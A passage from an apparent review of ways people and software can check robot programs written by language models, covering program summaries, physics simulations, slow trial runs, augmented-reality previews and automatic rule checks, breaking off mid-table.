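A summary can describe the program correctly and still omit a problem that neither the user nor the model thought about. *This Sounds Unclear* (Andrao, Morra and colleagues, 2024) studied such gaps in programs for smart homes. Sixteen people, half of them expert programmers, watched short silent videos of a home that reacts to events, for instance by opening the windows when it gets warmer during the day. They then wrote instructions for making the home behave that way.

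The researchers chose 34 instructions that were ambiguous but mentioned everything in the video, and GPT-4 turned each into a Python program. They judged 32 of the programs (94%) to be correct. They then asked GPT-4 to list the ambiguities in the instructions and checked whether the programs had dealt with the 237 it listed.

| Kind of ambiguity | Resolved | Partly resolved | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
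| Outcome, such as when an action ends or what happens if it fails | 13 | 4 | 66 |
| Wording, such as what counts as "day" | 31 | 3 | 21 |
| Missing detail, such as how far to close the curtains | 14 | 4 | 37 |
| Sensors, such as false signals from a motion detector | 19 | 1 | 24 |

Andrao and colleagues report that overall, 28% of the gaps were resolved, 5% were partly resolved and 67% were not addressed, though their counts for the four kinds of gap add up to 32%, 5% and 62%. Either way, most of the gaps remained, especially those that matter most for safety. The programs rarely covered what to do if a door failed to close, or the danger of lighting a fireplace automatically.

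GPT-4 found these ambiguities only when the researchers asked about them. The researchers suggest that a model should identify ambiguities and settle them with the user before it writes any code. A robot system could do the same and use the summary to show how the program handles each one. It would have to be selective, because GPT-4 listed about seven ambiguities per instruction and some were trivial, such as that the instruction might need translating into English.

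### What a useful summary contains

Nobody seems to have tested how well end users find faults in robot programs when given different kinds of summary. But the examples and studies suggest that a summary should include numbers with their units, stopping conditions, assumptions, and what happens if something fails. The table shows what this could look like for the apple program, on a robot that halts half a second after its last command.

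| Content | Summary of the apple program | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers with units | The robot moves to its own right at 10 centimetres a second. | The code and the phrase for `set_velocity` |
| Stopping condition | It moves until the camera detects an "apple". The program has no stop command, so the robot halts half a second later. | The code and the library's documentation |
| Assumptions | You didn't give a speed, so the model chose one. The program doesn't check for obstacles. | The model's comparison of the request with the code |
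| Failure | If there is no apple, the robot keeps moving. There is no time limit. | A fixed rule for loops |

The last row is probably the most useful, because people tend to overlook what is missing. If the software states that a time limit is missing, the reader can object. Fixed rules can reliably generate such statements for loops without a limit and for commands whose success the program never checks.

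The assumptions are harder to list, since no fixed rule can work out everything a person meant by a request. A language model has to do it and may miss some, so the summary should show which sentences come from the model and which from fixed rules. The model could also add an opening sentence about the program's purpose, which rules can't supply.

This kind of summary would show that the basketball program calculates a speed from pixels and metres with no upper limit, runs a loop that never ends, assumes the largest orange object is the ball, and has no instruction for losing sight of the ball. A sports coach might not understand the first item but could easily object to the other three.

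Showing a program's results would also help, where the software can provide them. Several business users wanted graphs or other concrete output instead of abstract methods. In *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (2024), 14 of 20 people found explanations based on a query's actual results easier to understand than a model's free-form description. Before a robot moves, a summary can at least give calculated results, such as "the cup will end up 10 centimetres to the right of where it is now".

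A household that receives thirty such summaries a day will soon stop reading the lines that never change. The software could put new or changed lines at the top and mark any number that differs from the last approved version.

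## What does a trial run reveal that the text does not?

Even an accurate summary describes only what the program commands. A trial run, either in simulation or on the real robot moving slowly, lets a person see what those commands do to the arm and the things it touches.

### How a simulated trial works

Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, describe a system for two robot arms at a kitchen table. The user types a request, and GPT-5.1 turns it into a list of commands such as `pick_and_place` and `pour`, with their parameters. This is a very simple program, with no conditions or loops. The user can run it in simulation as often as they like before sending it to the real arms. Each trial has four steps:

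1. Copy the scene. A camera that measures depth as well as colour records the table, vision software works out where the objects are, and the simulator places a model of each one in the same position.
2. Run the program. The simulated arms receive the same commands as the real ones, through the same motion-control software.
3. Compute motion and contact. The simulator moves forward in small steps, about 200 a second. At each step it works out the forces on the arms and objects, including gravity and the push of anything they touch, and updates their positions.
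4. Show the result. The user watches the whole run and can then select any command to see that part again.

Some simulations leave out most of the third step and draw only the arm's path. One participant's plan for setting a table shows the difference. The arm picks up a bowl and a spoon at a height of 1.01, but releases the bowl at 1.03 and the spoon at 1.11. These heights seem to be in metres, so the spoon falls about ten centimetres.

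A path-only simulation would show the gripper opening above the table, but not what the spoon does next. A simulation with physics shows the spoon falling and whether it bounces off the table. A careful reader could also find the 1.11 in the text, but the plan has more than twenty commands, most with seven numbers.

Another participant's plan drops two cups and a bowl into a box from almost the same point. The text doesn't show whether the second cup will land on the first and roll out.

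### Faults in programs that look correct

In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for an industrial arm made by ABB and ran them in the company's simulator. In one task, the arm used a suction cup to move boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. The boxes were 100 millimetres tall, and the program released each one with the cup 140 millimetres above the pallet, 40 millimetres more than the height of the box.

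With boxes 200 millimetres tall, the same release height put the cup 60 millimetres below the top of the box, and the box didn't come off. The program had passed a check of its structure, and the arm could reach every position. A review of the program's content only partly caught the problem because it didn't account for the suction cup's geometry. Raising the release height by 100 millimetres, the height difference between the two boxes, solved the problem.

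A real suction cup can't sink into a box, so a real arm running this program would more likely have pressed the box against the pallet, perhaps hard enough to crush it. The simulation therefore revealed the fault but not its effect on a real box.

In a second task, the arm had to stack 14 boxes in a pyramid. The program for the shorter boxes worked on the first attempt. For the taller ones, which went on a different pallet, the first two attempts failed because some positions were out of reach. The third attempt placed six boxes before a wrist joint went out of range. This fault depended on the positions of the boxes, the shape of the arm and the joint angles it had reached over several cycles, so even an expert would have struggled to find it by reading the code. Someone who watched only the first five boxes would also have missed it.

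Nobody had to notice these failures by eye. Software checked where the boxes ended up and read the error messages from the robot's controller.

### What the SHRIMP study measured

Schroder and colleagues tested their system with 35 people. Each had to set a table, pour two cups into a bowl as a snack, or clear the table into a box. They did their task three times, each time with a different version of the interface and up to ten minutes for planning. The order of the versions varied between people.

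In the full version, people could see the plan, step through it and edit its parameters. A view-only version showed the main commands but didn't let people step through them or edit the parameters. The third version hid the plan, so people could only watch the simulation and reword their request.

On average, people rated their control at 3.50 out of 5 for the full version and 3.15 for the version with no visible plan. Average ratings for transparency, which covers how clear and predictable the robot's behaviour is, were 4.77 and 4.34 out of 7. Both differences were small but statistically significant. The view-only version didn't differ significantly from either of the others on these measures, so there is no good evidence that seeing the main commands helps by itself.

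The full version also took more effort, with a workload score of 37.9 out of 100 compared with 29.9 for the view-only version. In separate analyses of each task, this difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three. One participant said that wanting to check the robot's response at every step slowed them down. The higher workload may therefore partly reflect more careful checking.

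Task success didn't differ significantly between the versions. The researchers gave one point for each of three subtasks, such as placing the cup within ten centimetres of the bowl. People may have felt more in control without getting better results, or the study may have been too small to detect an improvement.

All three versions included the simulation, so the study can't show how much it helped. People ran an average of 7.6 simulations per task with the full version, 4.3 with the view-only version and 4.7 without a visible plan. But Schroder and colleagues didn't report how many faulty plans people caught in simulation, or how many they sent to the real arms. The software also corrected some faults before anyone saw the plan, for instance by raising an arm's path if it would hit an object.

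Six participants complained that similar requests produced different plans, so anyone who rewords a request after a successful trial has to run another.

### Do people notice what a simulation shows?

The best available measurement comes from *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), in which Rosen, Whitney and colleagues asked 32 novices to judge whether each of 14 planned arm movements would hit blocks on a table. On a monitor, participants saw a 3D model of the arm at successive points along its path, and they could turn the view with a mouse. They judged 66% of the movements correctly and took about 19 seconds on each.

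Participants also watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. They were right in 60% of cases, which wasn't significantly different from the result with the monitor. Accuracy was higher, at 76%, in a third version that used a headset to draw the path over the real table.

These percentages combine missed collisions with false alarms. To account for people who tend to call everything dangerous, Rosen and colleagues also calculated a score called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

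d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A score of zero means the person can't tell colliding movements from safe ones. The average score on the monitor was 0.94. A person with that score and no bias towards either answer would catch about 68% of the collisions and wrongly flag about 32% of the safe movements.

The monitor showed only the path, and the researchers had arranged the blocks so that some hid others. In a physics simulation, a block falls over when the arm hits it, which should be much easier to notice. Nobody appears to have measured how many faults people find by watching generated programs run in such a simulation. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *EduSim-LLM*, ran generated code for 108 instructions in a simulator designed for beginners, and six of the runs failed. They didn't test whether beginners could identify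 the six failures.

Even trained viewers sometimes disagree about whether a robot video shows a failure. For *RoboGaze* (2026), two people with robotics training labelled each video in an AI-generated set. Their agreement was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Contact may be particularly hard to judge from pictures. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) found in *FailBench* that AI systems judged recorded robot attempts well when an object visibly moved, but did little better than guessing when success depended on whether two parts touched. People might do better, but they can't see contact that the camera angle hides either. With automatic checks like those of Kim and colleagues, viewers don't have to rely on sight alone.

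### One run may show one path out of eight

A SHRIMP plan has no conditions, so a single run shows all its commands. Most of the programs in earlier sections do have conditions, and a run shows only what happens for one set of answers. Suppose an arm carries a cup, with speeds in metres per second:

```
speed = 0.2
if cup_is_empty():
    speed = 0.8
if path_is_blocked():
    raise_arm()
if person_is_near():
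    speed = speed / 2
carry_cup(speed)
```

Each of the three conditions can be true or false, so the program has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, or fewer if some combinations can't occur. If the workplace limits speed near people to 0.3 metres per second, two of these eight paths exceed that limit.

| Cup empty? | Path blocked? | Person near? | Speed | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.2 | Yes |
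| No | No | Yes | 0.1 | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | 0.2 | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 0.8 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.4 | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.8 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.4 | No |

A trial with a full cup, a clear path and nobody nearby shows only the first row. A more careful tester might then try an empty cup, a blocked path and a nearby person, one at a time. Those four runs would execute every line of the program and all look fine, because the fault appears only when the cup is empty and a person is near.

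A reviewer can work out from the program that the arm can move at up to 0.4 near a person, half of 0.8. A trial run is better for finding out whether the cup stays upright at that speed.

Hu and colleagues ran each program 100 times in randomly varied scenes, which works well for short programs. A program with three yes-or-no conditions has eight paths, and if each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, 100 runs will almost certainly cover them all. With ten conditions there are 1,024 paths, and 100 runs have about a 91% chance of missing any particular one. Loops add more paths, because a condition inside a loop can have a different answer on each pass.

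### When the copy differs from the room

A simulation that covers every path can still be wrong, because it contains only what people or sensors have put into it. In SHRIMP, the simulator and the model that writes the plan both get the objects' positions from the same camera. If the vision software places a cup three centimetres too far to the left, the plan sends the gripper there, and the simulated cup is there too. The simulated arm picks up the cup, but the real one may close on air or knock the cup over. During the study, the researchers had to keep adjusting the window blinds because changes in the light affected object detection.

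People are harder to reproduce in a simulation than cups because they move. Someone may reach across the table after the camera has recorded it. The robot dog in Anthropic's experiment would have looked safe in simulation unless somebody had added the other team's table and the people sitting there.

Friction and mass can be wrong even if every object is in the right place. Suppose a gripper with two fingers squeezes a 300-gram mug with a force of five newtons from each side. Gravity pulls the mug down with about 2.9 newtons. The most that friction can hold is

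2 × friction coefficient × squeezing force.

If the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.5, friction can hold five newtons and the mug stays in the gripper, but a wet real mug with a coefficient of 0.2 slips because friction can hold only two newtons. The squeezing force may also differ from the simulation. The real grippers in the SHRIMP study don't accept direct commands for how hard their motors should turn, so the software has to approximate those commands.

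A tester can allow for some of these errors by repeating the run with a heavier mug, a more slippery surface or a cup three centimetres to the side. A program that fails after such small changes is probably not ready for the real robot.

### A slow run on the real robot

Running the program slowly on the real robot removes the need to guess the friction or the cup's position. This counts as execution rather than inspection, so someone should first read the program or watch it in simulation.

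Factories have long worked this way. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a speed limit of 250 millimetres (ten inches) per second for any part of a robot while a person programs it in manual mode. The limit is meant to give people time to avoid dangerous contact. If someone takes half a second to react, an arm at this speed travels 12.5 centimetres, compared with 50 centimetres at one metre per second. OSHA (1987) reported that the US standard of the time already recommended this limit.

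Testing can itself be dangerous. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during work such as programming, testing and adjustment, when workers are often within the robot's reach. In one of OSHA's examples, a robot made an unexpected movement during programming and hit a worker. One possible cause OSHA lists is that the worker didn't know which movements to expect. With generated code, the person beside the robot is even less likely to know, because they didn't write it.

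A slow run also hides faults that depend on speed. A full cup may stay steady at 250 millimetres per second and spill at 800. Slow runs can also mislead a tester when a program relies on timing. If the robot dog had obeyed the limit of 250 millimetres per second but still walked for five seconds, it would have covered 1.25 metres instead of five and might have stopped well short of the table.

Another test therefore comes between the slow run and automatic operation. OSHA's manual defines "attended program verification" as a stage when a person inside the robot's working area checks its tasks at the programmed speed. For a new program, it makes sense to do this only after a complete slow run. Once the robot operates automatically, barriers or sensors have to protect the operator. One complete cycle without trouble doesn't rule out two problems that the manual warns about. Some movements occur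 so rarely that they surprise people, and a change to the object or its surroundings can alter what the robot does.

OSHA's manual cites a 2012 US standard for its speed limit, and the rules have since changed. ISO (2025), the international standards body, lists new requirements for operating modes among the main changes in its current standard for industrial robots. According to ANSI, the US standards body, these cover automatic operation and manual operation at reduced and high speed. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by KEBA, a maker of robot controls, describes the handling of speeds in the reduced-speed mode as a particularly welcome change. Anyone planning a test should therefore take the limit from the current edition.

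A companion standard, also from ISO (2025), counts the task program as part of the robot application, along with the robot, its tools and the objects it handles. A factory that replaces the program has therefore changed part of what it assessed for safety, even if the machine looks the same.

That standard doesn't apply to household robots, healthcare robots or service robots that the public can approach, and these are the robots for which end users are most likely to request generated programs. Slow trials would also take longer. A job that takes two minutes at one metre per second takes about eight at 250 millimetres per second, so a household with thirty such new programs a day would spend about four hours watching them.

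## Do augmented-reality previews help people judge a program?

An augmented-reality preview overlays the planned motion on the real workspace while the robot stands still. By contrast, a simulation on a monitor shows a copy of the room, and a slow trial moves the real arm. People can view the preview through a headset or tablet, or a projector can display it on the workspace itself. Macciò, Carfì and Mastrogiovanni (2022), in *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration*, chose a headset because tablets occupy the hands, and projectors need complex calibration and show only flat images. Researchers often call headset previews "mixed reality".

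### How a preview works

Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2025), in *ERUPT*, describe an open-source toolkit that produces a preview in four steps:

1. Align the display with the robot. The user puts a marker, a pattern that a camera can recognise, on a surface that the headset has scanned. The software places the base of a virtual robot there.
2. Describe the obstacles. The headset's scan can supply boxes around the furniture, and the user can add others, for instance where a person is likely to stand.
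3. Compute the motion. The user sets a start and a goal, and MoveIt, a widely used planning program, looks for a path that avoids the obstacles.
4. Draw the result. A virtual robot moves along the path while the user walks around it. If the user is satisfied, pressing a button sends the path to the real robot.

ERUPT doesn't use a language model, and its developers have measured its speed but not yet tested it with users. To preview a generated program, software would have to repeat the third step for each movement command, such as `move_to`, and save the resulting joint angles and times. *ROS2MR* (Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) converts saved motions of this kind into files that a headset plays at 30 positions a second. The headset needs no connection to the robot, so a reviewer could watch the motion before anyone switches the robot on.

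The software can also draw the arm's path as a line or fill in all the space the arm will occupy, instead of showing the arm moving. *ReachVox* (2025) reports a pilot study in which six people saw a cloud of semi-transparent robot poses in virtual reality, where the headset replaces the whole view. The cloud helped them choose safe positions, but it cluttered the view and hid important parts of the work area. It would be more useful for deciding where to stand than for checking whether a cup will land on its saucer.

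### What it can and can't answer

Augmented-reality previews are well suited to questions about space. A person can look at the top shelf and see whether the virtual gripper reaches it, or stand in their usual spot and see whether the virtual arm passes through it. On a monitor, they would have to rotate a 3D model with a mouse and work out where they would be in it.

The viewer can also notice objects missing from the headset's scan. If someone puts a vase on the table after the scan, the planner may route the arm through it. A person in the room will see the virtual arm pass through the real vase, while a simulation based on the old scan would show an empty table.

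Force and grip are harder to judge. The files from ROS2MR record the gripper only as open or closed, so a gripper that crushes a paper cup looks the same as one that holds it gently. The viewer also sees only one path through the program, as in a simulated run, so faults in other branches stay hidden.

### Do people catch more collisions?

The best evidence that augmented-reality previews help comes from the collision experiment by Rosen and colleagues. Novices were right more often with a headset (76%) than with a monitor (66%), and they took 12 seconds per movement instead of 19. The researchers call this a 62% decrease in time, but the decrease is about 38%; novices took 62% longer with the monitor than with the headset.

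The average d′ score was 1.79 with the headset and 0.94 with the monitor. This score measures how well people tell dangerous movements from safe ones, after accounting for any tendency to call everything dangerous. Suppose ten of 100 planned movements would hit something, and the person checking them has no bias towards either answer. With the headset score, that person would catch about eight of the ten and wrongly stop 17 of the 90 safe movements. With the monitor score, they would catch about seven and wrongly stop 29. The headset would therefore prevent about one missed collision and 12 false alarms. Fewer false alarms matter if colleagues are waiting for the robot.

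Some of the headset's advantage may come from seeing the real blocks rather than from seeing the virtual arm. People at the monitor saw the blocks as a cloud of points from a single depth sensor. Seeing the real blocks is still a benefit of an augmented-reality preview, but a better scan might narrow the gap.

Participants rated watching the real arm with a stop button as slightly more usable than using the headset, but the difference wasn't significant. They judged fewer movements correctly when watching the real arm.

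Macciò and colleagues tested whether a preview prevents real collisions. Twelve people each built a wooden chair twice with a two-armed robot that fetched parts and tools. In one session they wore a headset that showed a virtual robot making each movement three seconds before the real one. They had significantly fewer unintended collisions in that session, and at least half of them had none. They also helped the robot more often, for instance by adjusting a tool so the robot could grasp it. The preview didn't save any time.

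Participants lined up the parts with virtual copies before the headset session, but the researchers set out the parts for the other session, so people may have known the layout better when they had the preview. The robot also moved after three seconds whether or not anyone approved, so the experiment shows how useful the preview is as a warning, not as a way to inspect a program before it runs.

Neither experiment used programs written by a language model. Rosen and colleagues prepared the arm movements in advance, and the robot that helped build the chair followed a fixed script.

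### Fixing errors and writing programs

Other experiments measure how well people work with a headset once they know what to do. In *Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, Kumar, Simangunsong and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to clear up after a robot had scattered six cubes. Participants stood at a table away from the robot and clicked on cubes and bins to tell the arm what to move. The results cover 20 of the participants.

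| Display | Average time | Usability compared with camera pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual robot on the participant's real table | 3 min 57 s | 11 points higher |
| Virtual robot in virtual reality | 4 min 15 s | No significant difference |
| Camera pictures only | 4 min 16 s | – |

The researchers had told participants what had gone wrong, so the results don't show whether people would have noticed the error. Participants controlled the robot themselves, without a language model, and couldn't see its real surroundings directly. Some complained that the virtual robot stood on a round table while the real table was rectangular. Remote reviewers would lose one of the main benefits of a preview, because they would see a vase beside the real robot only if a camera or the software had detected it.

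Leins, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Programming with Augmented Reality*, had 71 people program a real robot arm to move a workpiece. One group used the arm's ordinary control panel and written instructions. The other used a headset that drew arrows at the arm's joints and marked the programmed positions in the workspace. Overall, the headset didn't significantly improve usability or reduce mental effort.

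The headset may still have helped people who find it hard to picture movement. With the control panel, people who scored higher on a test of mentally rotating shapes found the system easier to use, but with the headset, scores made no clear difference. Leins and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and participants were writing their own programs, not checking a model's. If the pattern holds, a preview would be most useful to people who struggle to picture an arm's movement from `x`, `y` and `z` values.

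### What users noticed in PRogramAR

*PRogramAR* (Ikeda and Szafir, 2024) tested a system in which users write rules such as "if box 1 is in zone 1, move box 1 to zone 2". The system does not use a language model. Users create the zones as coloured blocks of space in the real workspace. A rule is green while its condition is true and red while it is false. Before running a rule, users can watch a virtual robot, overlaid on the real one, carry it out.

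Seventeen people aged 18 to 83 programmed a robot for three shared tasks. In the first, the robot had to put away boxes of parts. In the second, it had to fetch boxes so that the person could assemble the parts inside. In the third, it had to fetch boxes and put them away again after assembly. Ikeda and Szafir analysed the 83-year-old's results separately because this person couldn't assemble the small parts and did a modified version. Half of the other 16 had never programmed. Eleven of the 16 finished the first task in time, ten the second and eleven the third.

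Seven of the 16 participants said that the simulated motion gave them confidence in their program, and four found the colours particularly helpful. One of these four saw from the colours that a box wasn't in its zone, and moved the zone. The program's text wouldn't show that fault, because "if box 1 is in zone 1" reads the same wherever the zone is.

The colours show only the current status of each rule. A red rule may turn green as soon as somebody puts down a box. The user will see the resulting motion in advance only if they also simulate that rule.

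People's confidence doesn't show that they found faults. The researchers didn't count how many faulty rules people corrected before running them, and they had no comparison group without the preview. After the first task, 11 of the 16 participants no longer felt they needed the simulation. That may be reasonable for people who write their own rules and have learned what the robot does with them. Skipping the simulation would be riskier with a language model, which can write a different program for a similar request.

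The system also showed no motion when the planner couldn't find a path, only an error message above the robot. Four people struggled with the third task because they couldn't understand these messages. One of them had moved a zone by accident. Ikeda and Szafir suggest showing the motion and highlighting the collision instead.

They also suggested having a model such as GPT-4 write the rules. *MARCER* (2025) describes such a system, in which a language model turns a spoken request into an action plan that the user can check and adjust in augmented reality. A poster about the project, *MARCER* (2024), gives the example request "Move the groceries that are on the table to the shelves." A preview of that plan could show that the arm can't reach the top shelf, or that the robot is about to put away somebody's handbag with the groceries. MARCER's evaluation explored usability rather than how often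 users would stop a faulty plan.

| System or study | Where the robot's actions came from | Language model? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen and colleagues | Movements prepared by the researchers | No | Correct predictions of collisions |
| Macciò and colleagues | A fixed script | No | Collisions, help given to the robot, time |
| PRogramAR | Rules written by users | No | Task completion, usability, opinions |
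| MARCER | Plans from spoken requests | Yes | Usability |
| ERUPT | Goals set by users | No | Speed of the software |
| Kumar and colleagues | Users' clicks | No | Time to fix a known error, usability, workload |
| Leins and colleagues | Programs written by users | No | Usability, mental effort |

No published experiment appears to have compared how many faults people find in programs written by language models with and without an augmented-reality preview. The results from Rosen and colleagues give good reason to expect that a preview would help people find collisions, but not that it would help them find a wrong grip or an untested branch.

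### How a preview can mislead

The virtual robot has to be in the right place. Some participants in the experiment by Rosen and colleagues noticed that the drawn motion didn't always line up with the real arm. Even a small error in the marker's angle can matter. If a marker ten centimetres wide has one end 3.5 millimetres further forward than the other, everything the headset draws is turned by about two degrees.

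The UR5e, a common robot arm, can reach 850 millimetres. If it stretches straight ahead along the x axis, the real gripper ends up at (850, 0). The headset draws it at

(850 × cos 2°, 850 × sin 2°) = (849.5, 29.7).

The drawn gripper is therefore three centimetres to one side of the real one. In the preview, it might pass two centimetres to the left of a glass that the real gripper would hit. If the error tilted the drawing upwards instead, the drawn gripper could seem to clear a shelf that the real one would hit.

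The displacement grows with distance from the robot's base. The last column uses the reach of the largest arm available in the ROS2MR application.

| Angular error | 200 mm from the base | 850 mm | 3,100 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 2 mm | 7 mm | 27 mm |
| 1° | 3 mm | 15 mm | 54 mm |
| 2° | 7 mm | 30 mm | 108 mm |
| 5° | 17 mm | 74 mm | 270 mm |

A user who checks the alignment near the base could easily miss a two-degree error. It would be better to check that a virtual dot falls on a known point at the far edge of the table.

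The drawn path can also be wrong between its start and end. Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues found a joint-angle error of 0.85 degrees when a file contained few positions and no joint speeds. An error of that size in the base joint would move the gripper of a fully stretched UR5e by about 13 millimetres. The error almost disappeared when the file included joint speeds, so developers should save them.

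Viewers may miss part of a preview even when it is drawn correctly. The HoloLens 2, the headset used in PRogramAR and the chair experiment, shows virtual objects only within a window that spans 52 degrees diagonally. At a distance of one metre, that diagonal is about 98 centimetres, while a UR5e arm can swing through a space 1.7 metres wide. Someone watching the gripper may not see the arm's elbow moving on the other side. The Meta Quest 3, which Leins and colleagues used, has a much wider field of view, 110 by 96 degrees.

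A preview can also mislead people about depth. The headset in the experiment by Rosen and colleagues didn't hide virtual objects behind real ones, so a previewed arm passing behind a box could look as if it were in front.

If something in the room changes after the preview, the model of the room becomes outdated. ERUPT handles only stationary obstacles. A reviewer may notice a vase that the scan missed, but not one that somebody puts down after the reviewer approves the motion.

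Finally, the robot may take a different path from the one in the preview. Many planners search by trying random arm positions, so two requests with the same start and goal can produce different paths. One might go over a box, and the other around the side where the reviewer is standing. ERUPT avoids this by sending the displayed path to the robot. PRogramAR sends one request to the planner when the user chooses to simulate and another when the user chooses to execute, so the robot could take a path the reviewer hasn't seen.

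A generated program has the same problem if `move_to` plans its path at run time. Saving the previewed path would solve it, but then the robot couldn't adapt to changes and would miss the cup if someone moved it five centimetres. A new plan might reach the cup, but the reviewer would have to watch another preview before approving it.

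## Which checks can software make before a person decides?

A person watching a preview has to notice what is wrong. An automatic check is software that compares a program, or the record of a simulated run, with written rules and reports any violations. The check can examine the program's text, its logic or the motion it produces.

| Level | Example rule | What the software examines |
|---|---|---|
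| Text | The gripper opening must be between 0 and 0.8 | Commands and parameters |
| Logic | Never move while the door is open | The order of commands on every route through the program |
| Motion | No part of the arm may move faster than one metre per second | The arm's position from moment to moment |

### Allowed commands and parameter limits

Text checks are the simplest, because the software only has to read the program. The filter in *Code as Policies* was a text check, but it looked for risks to the computer. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, apply the idea to robot commands. Their system for household robots, VeBot, has the model write in a small special-purpose language instead of Python:

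```
slam;
goto 1, 4, 90;
set_grip 0.8;
grasp "remote";
```

The `slam` command starts the software that maps the rooms and tracks the robot's position. The robot then drives to a point, opens its gripper and picks up a remote control. VeBot rejects `goto 1, 4` because the command needs a third value, the direction the robot should face. It also rejects undefined variables, gripper openings above 0.8, and a `goto` that comes before `slam`. The model receives the line number and cause of each error and writes a corrected version.

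*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) lists 29 text checks for faults in generated control code, including outputs outside fixed ranges, possible divisions by zero and branches that return no result.

Software can find undefined names and missing imports before the robot moves. These checks could have stopped every program that failed in the last round of Chen and Huang's pouring experiment.

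A text check can't determine which of two permitted values is right. If the speed limit is 0.5, `y=0.1` and `y=-0.1` both pass, although one of them sends the robot the wrong way. Software that tracks units could flag the drone program for taking the cosine of an angle in degrees, but only if developers had recorded the unit each command uses.

### Never move while the door is open

A logic check tests what happens in which order. Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug from a cupboard:

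```
open_door("cupboard")
if is_in("cupboard", "mug"):
    pick("mug")
    close_door("cupboard")
drive_to("table")
```

The rule is never to move while the door is open. In temporal logic, this is

G(moving → not door_open),

where G means "at all times" and the arrow means "implies". The software can test the rule in three steps:

1. Turn the program into a control-flow graph, a diagram with an arrow for each way the program can continue.
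2. Note what each command changes. For instance, `open_door` makes `door_open` true.
3. Follow the arrows and test the rule at every command.

The program calls `close_door` only if the mug is there, so if the mug is missing, the robot drives away with the door open. The checking software reports this path through the program, which a trial run with a mug in the cupboard would not have shown.

The check can finish even if the program contains loops. In this example the software tracks two facts, whether the door is open and whether the robot is holding the mug, so it has at most four combinations to test at each line. The same method would find the fault in the toy-collecting program, where the robot reaches `pick` with its gripper already full.

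The answer depends on what "move" means, and here it means driving. If it also covered the arm, the robot could never take a mug out of the cupboard. The check also assumes that `close_door` works. If the door sticks, the software's record will be wrong, so the robot also needs a sensor and a check at run time. *JARVIS* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for a laboratory arm, which must stay out of the area where a printer's carriage moves unless the printer reports that the carriage is parked in a particular position.

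Logic checks can also reveal dangers that don't appear in the program. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, asked an AI agent to have a robot arm heat vegetables in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can. One plan started the microwave with the can still inside, which broke the rule that a microwave must never be on with metal in it. A safer plan took the can out first. A person reading only the unsafe plan would not learn that there was a can. The software could find the problem because it had a list of the microwave's contents and what each object was made of.

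### Rules that users set themselves

These rules are written in temporal logic, which few end users know. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people state rules in English for plans that GPT-4 writes. In one scenario, a counsellor has to escort three relatives to a room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. The language model translates each rule into logic and back into English, and the user ticks the versions that are right. The user then sets a slider for how strictly each rule applies. A model checker, software that examines every state a plan can reach, lists the broken rules so that the language model can revise the plan.

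Twelve people tried the system with and without its main features. They rated the full version significantly higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than a version that didn't let them confirm the rules. Five gave up on that version within two attempts because it kept misreading their rules. These ratings are opinions, and the study didn't measure how many final plans were correct. The plans were also for escorting, cooking and scheduling rather than robot programs.

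The sliders suit a diary better than a robot because the software may leave a rule set below 100% out of a particular check, so a plan that breaks the rule can still count as valid. One participant kept two rules at 100% for patient safety but set the rule against anyone travelling unaccompanied to 70%. Four participants said they didn't understand what the percentages did. A robot system could offer sliders for preferences, such as which room to clean first, but not for safety rules.

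A user who checks only the English version of a rule can approve it without noticing that the formal version is wrong. In one published VeriPlan example, the English rule is that a robot should clean until it finishes or its battery runs out. In the formula beside it, the second condition is that the battery is *not* dead, so the robot could stop whenever it still had charge.

Current models make such mistakes often. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 translated 71% of household safety rules into an equivalent formula, and Claude Opus 4.7 translated 76%. People may not catch the mistakes by reading the formulas. In the *STL* experiment, 62 people judged whether sets of formal rules would let a player win a simple game safely. They chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time. They did worse on faulty rules than on sound ones, and replacing the symbols with English words made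 no significant difference. Those rules were longer than most household ones, so a single short rule may be easier to judge.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) used formal rules to block unsafe actions in simulated household tasks. When a language model translated the rules into formulas, 84% of runs were safe in one set of tasks and 94% in another. After experts had verified the formulas, every run was safe. An engineer could therefore prepare and test a collection of rules once for end users to choose from.

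Letting the model write both the program and the standard for judging it is riskier. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model turns the request into a specification and then writes code, which other software compares with the specification. If someone asks for a cup to go *by* the sink but the specification puts it *in* the sink, code that puts the cup in the sink will pass. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly warns that a planner that follows an incorrect formal rule will carry out the wrong task.

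### Speed, collisions and pinch points

In RoboCritics, a system by Kim and colleagues, a simulated run produces an execution trace that records the position of every part of the arm over time. Five checks examine this trace, and each reports no issue, a warning or an error.

| Check | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Space | The arm sweeps through more than half of its permitted workspace | The arm goes beyond the workspace |
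| Collision | The gripper comes too close to an object | The gripper overlaps an object |
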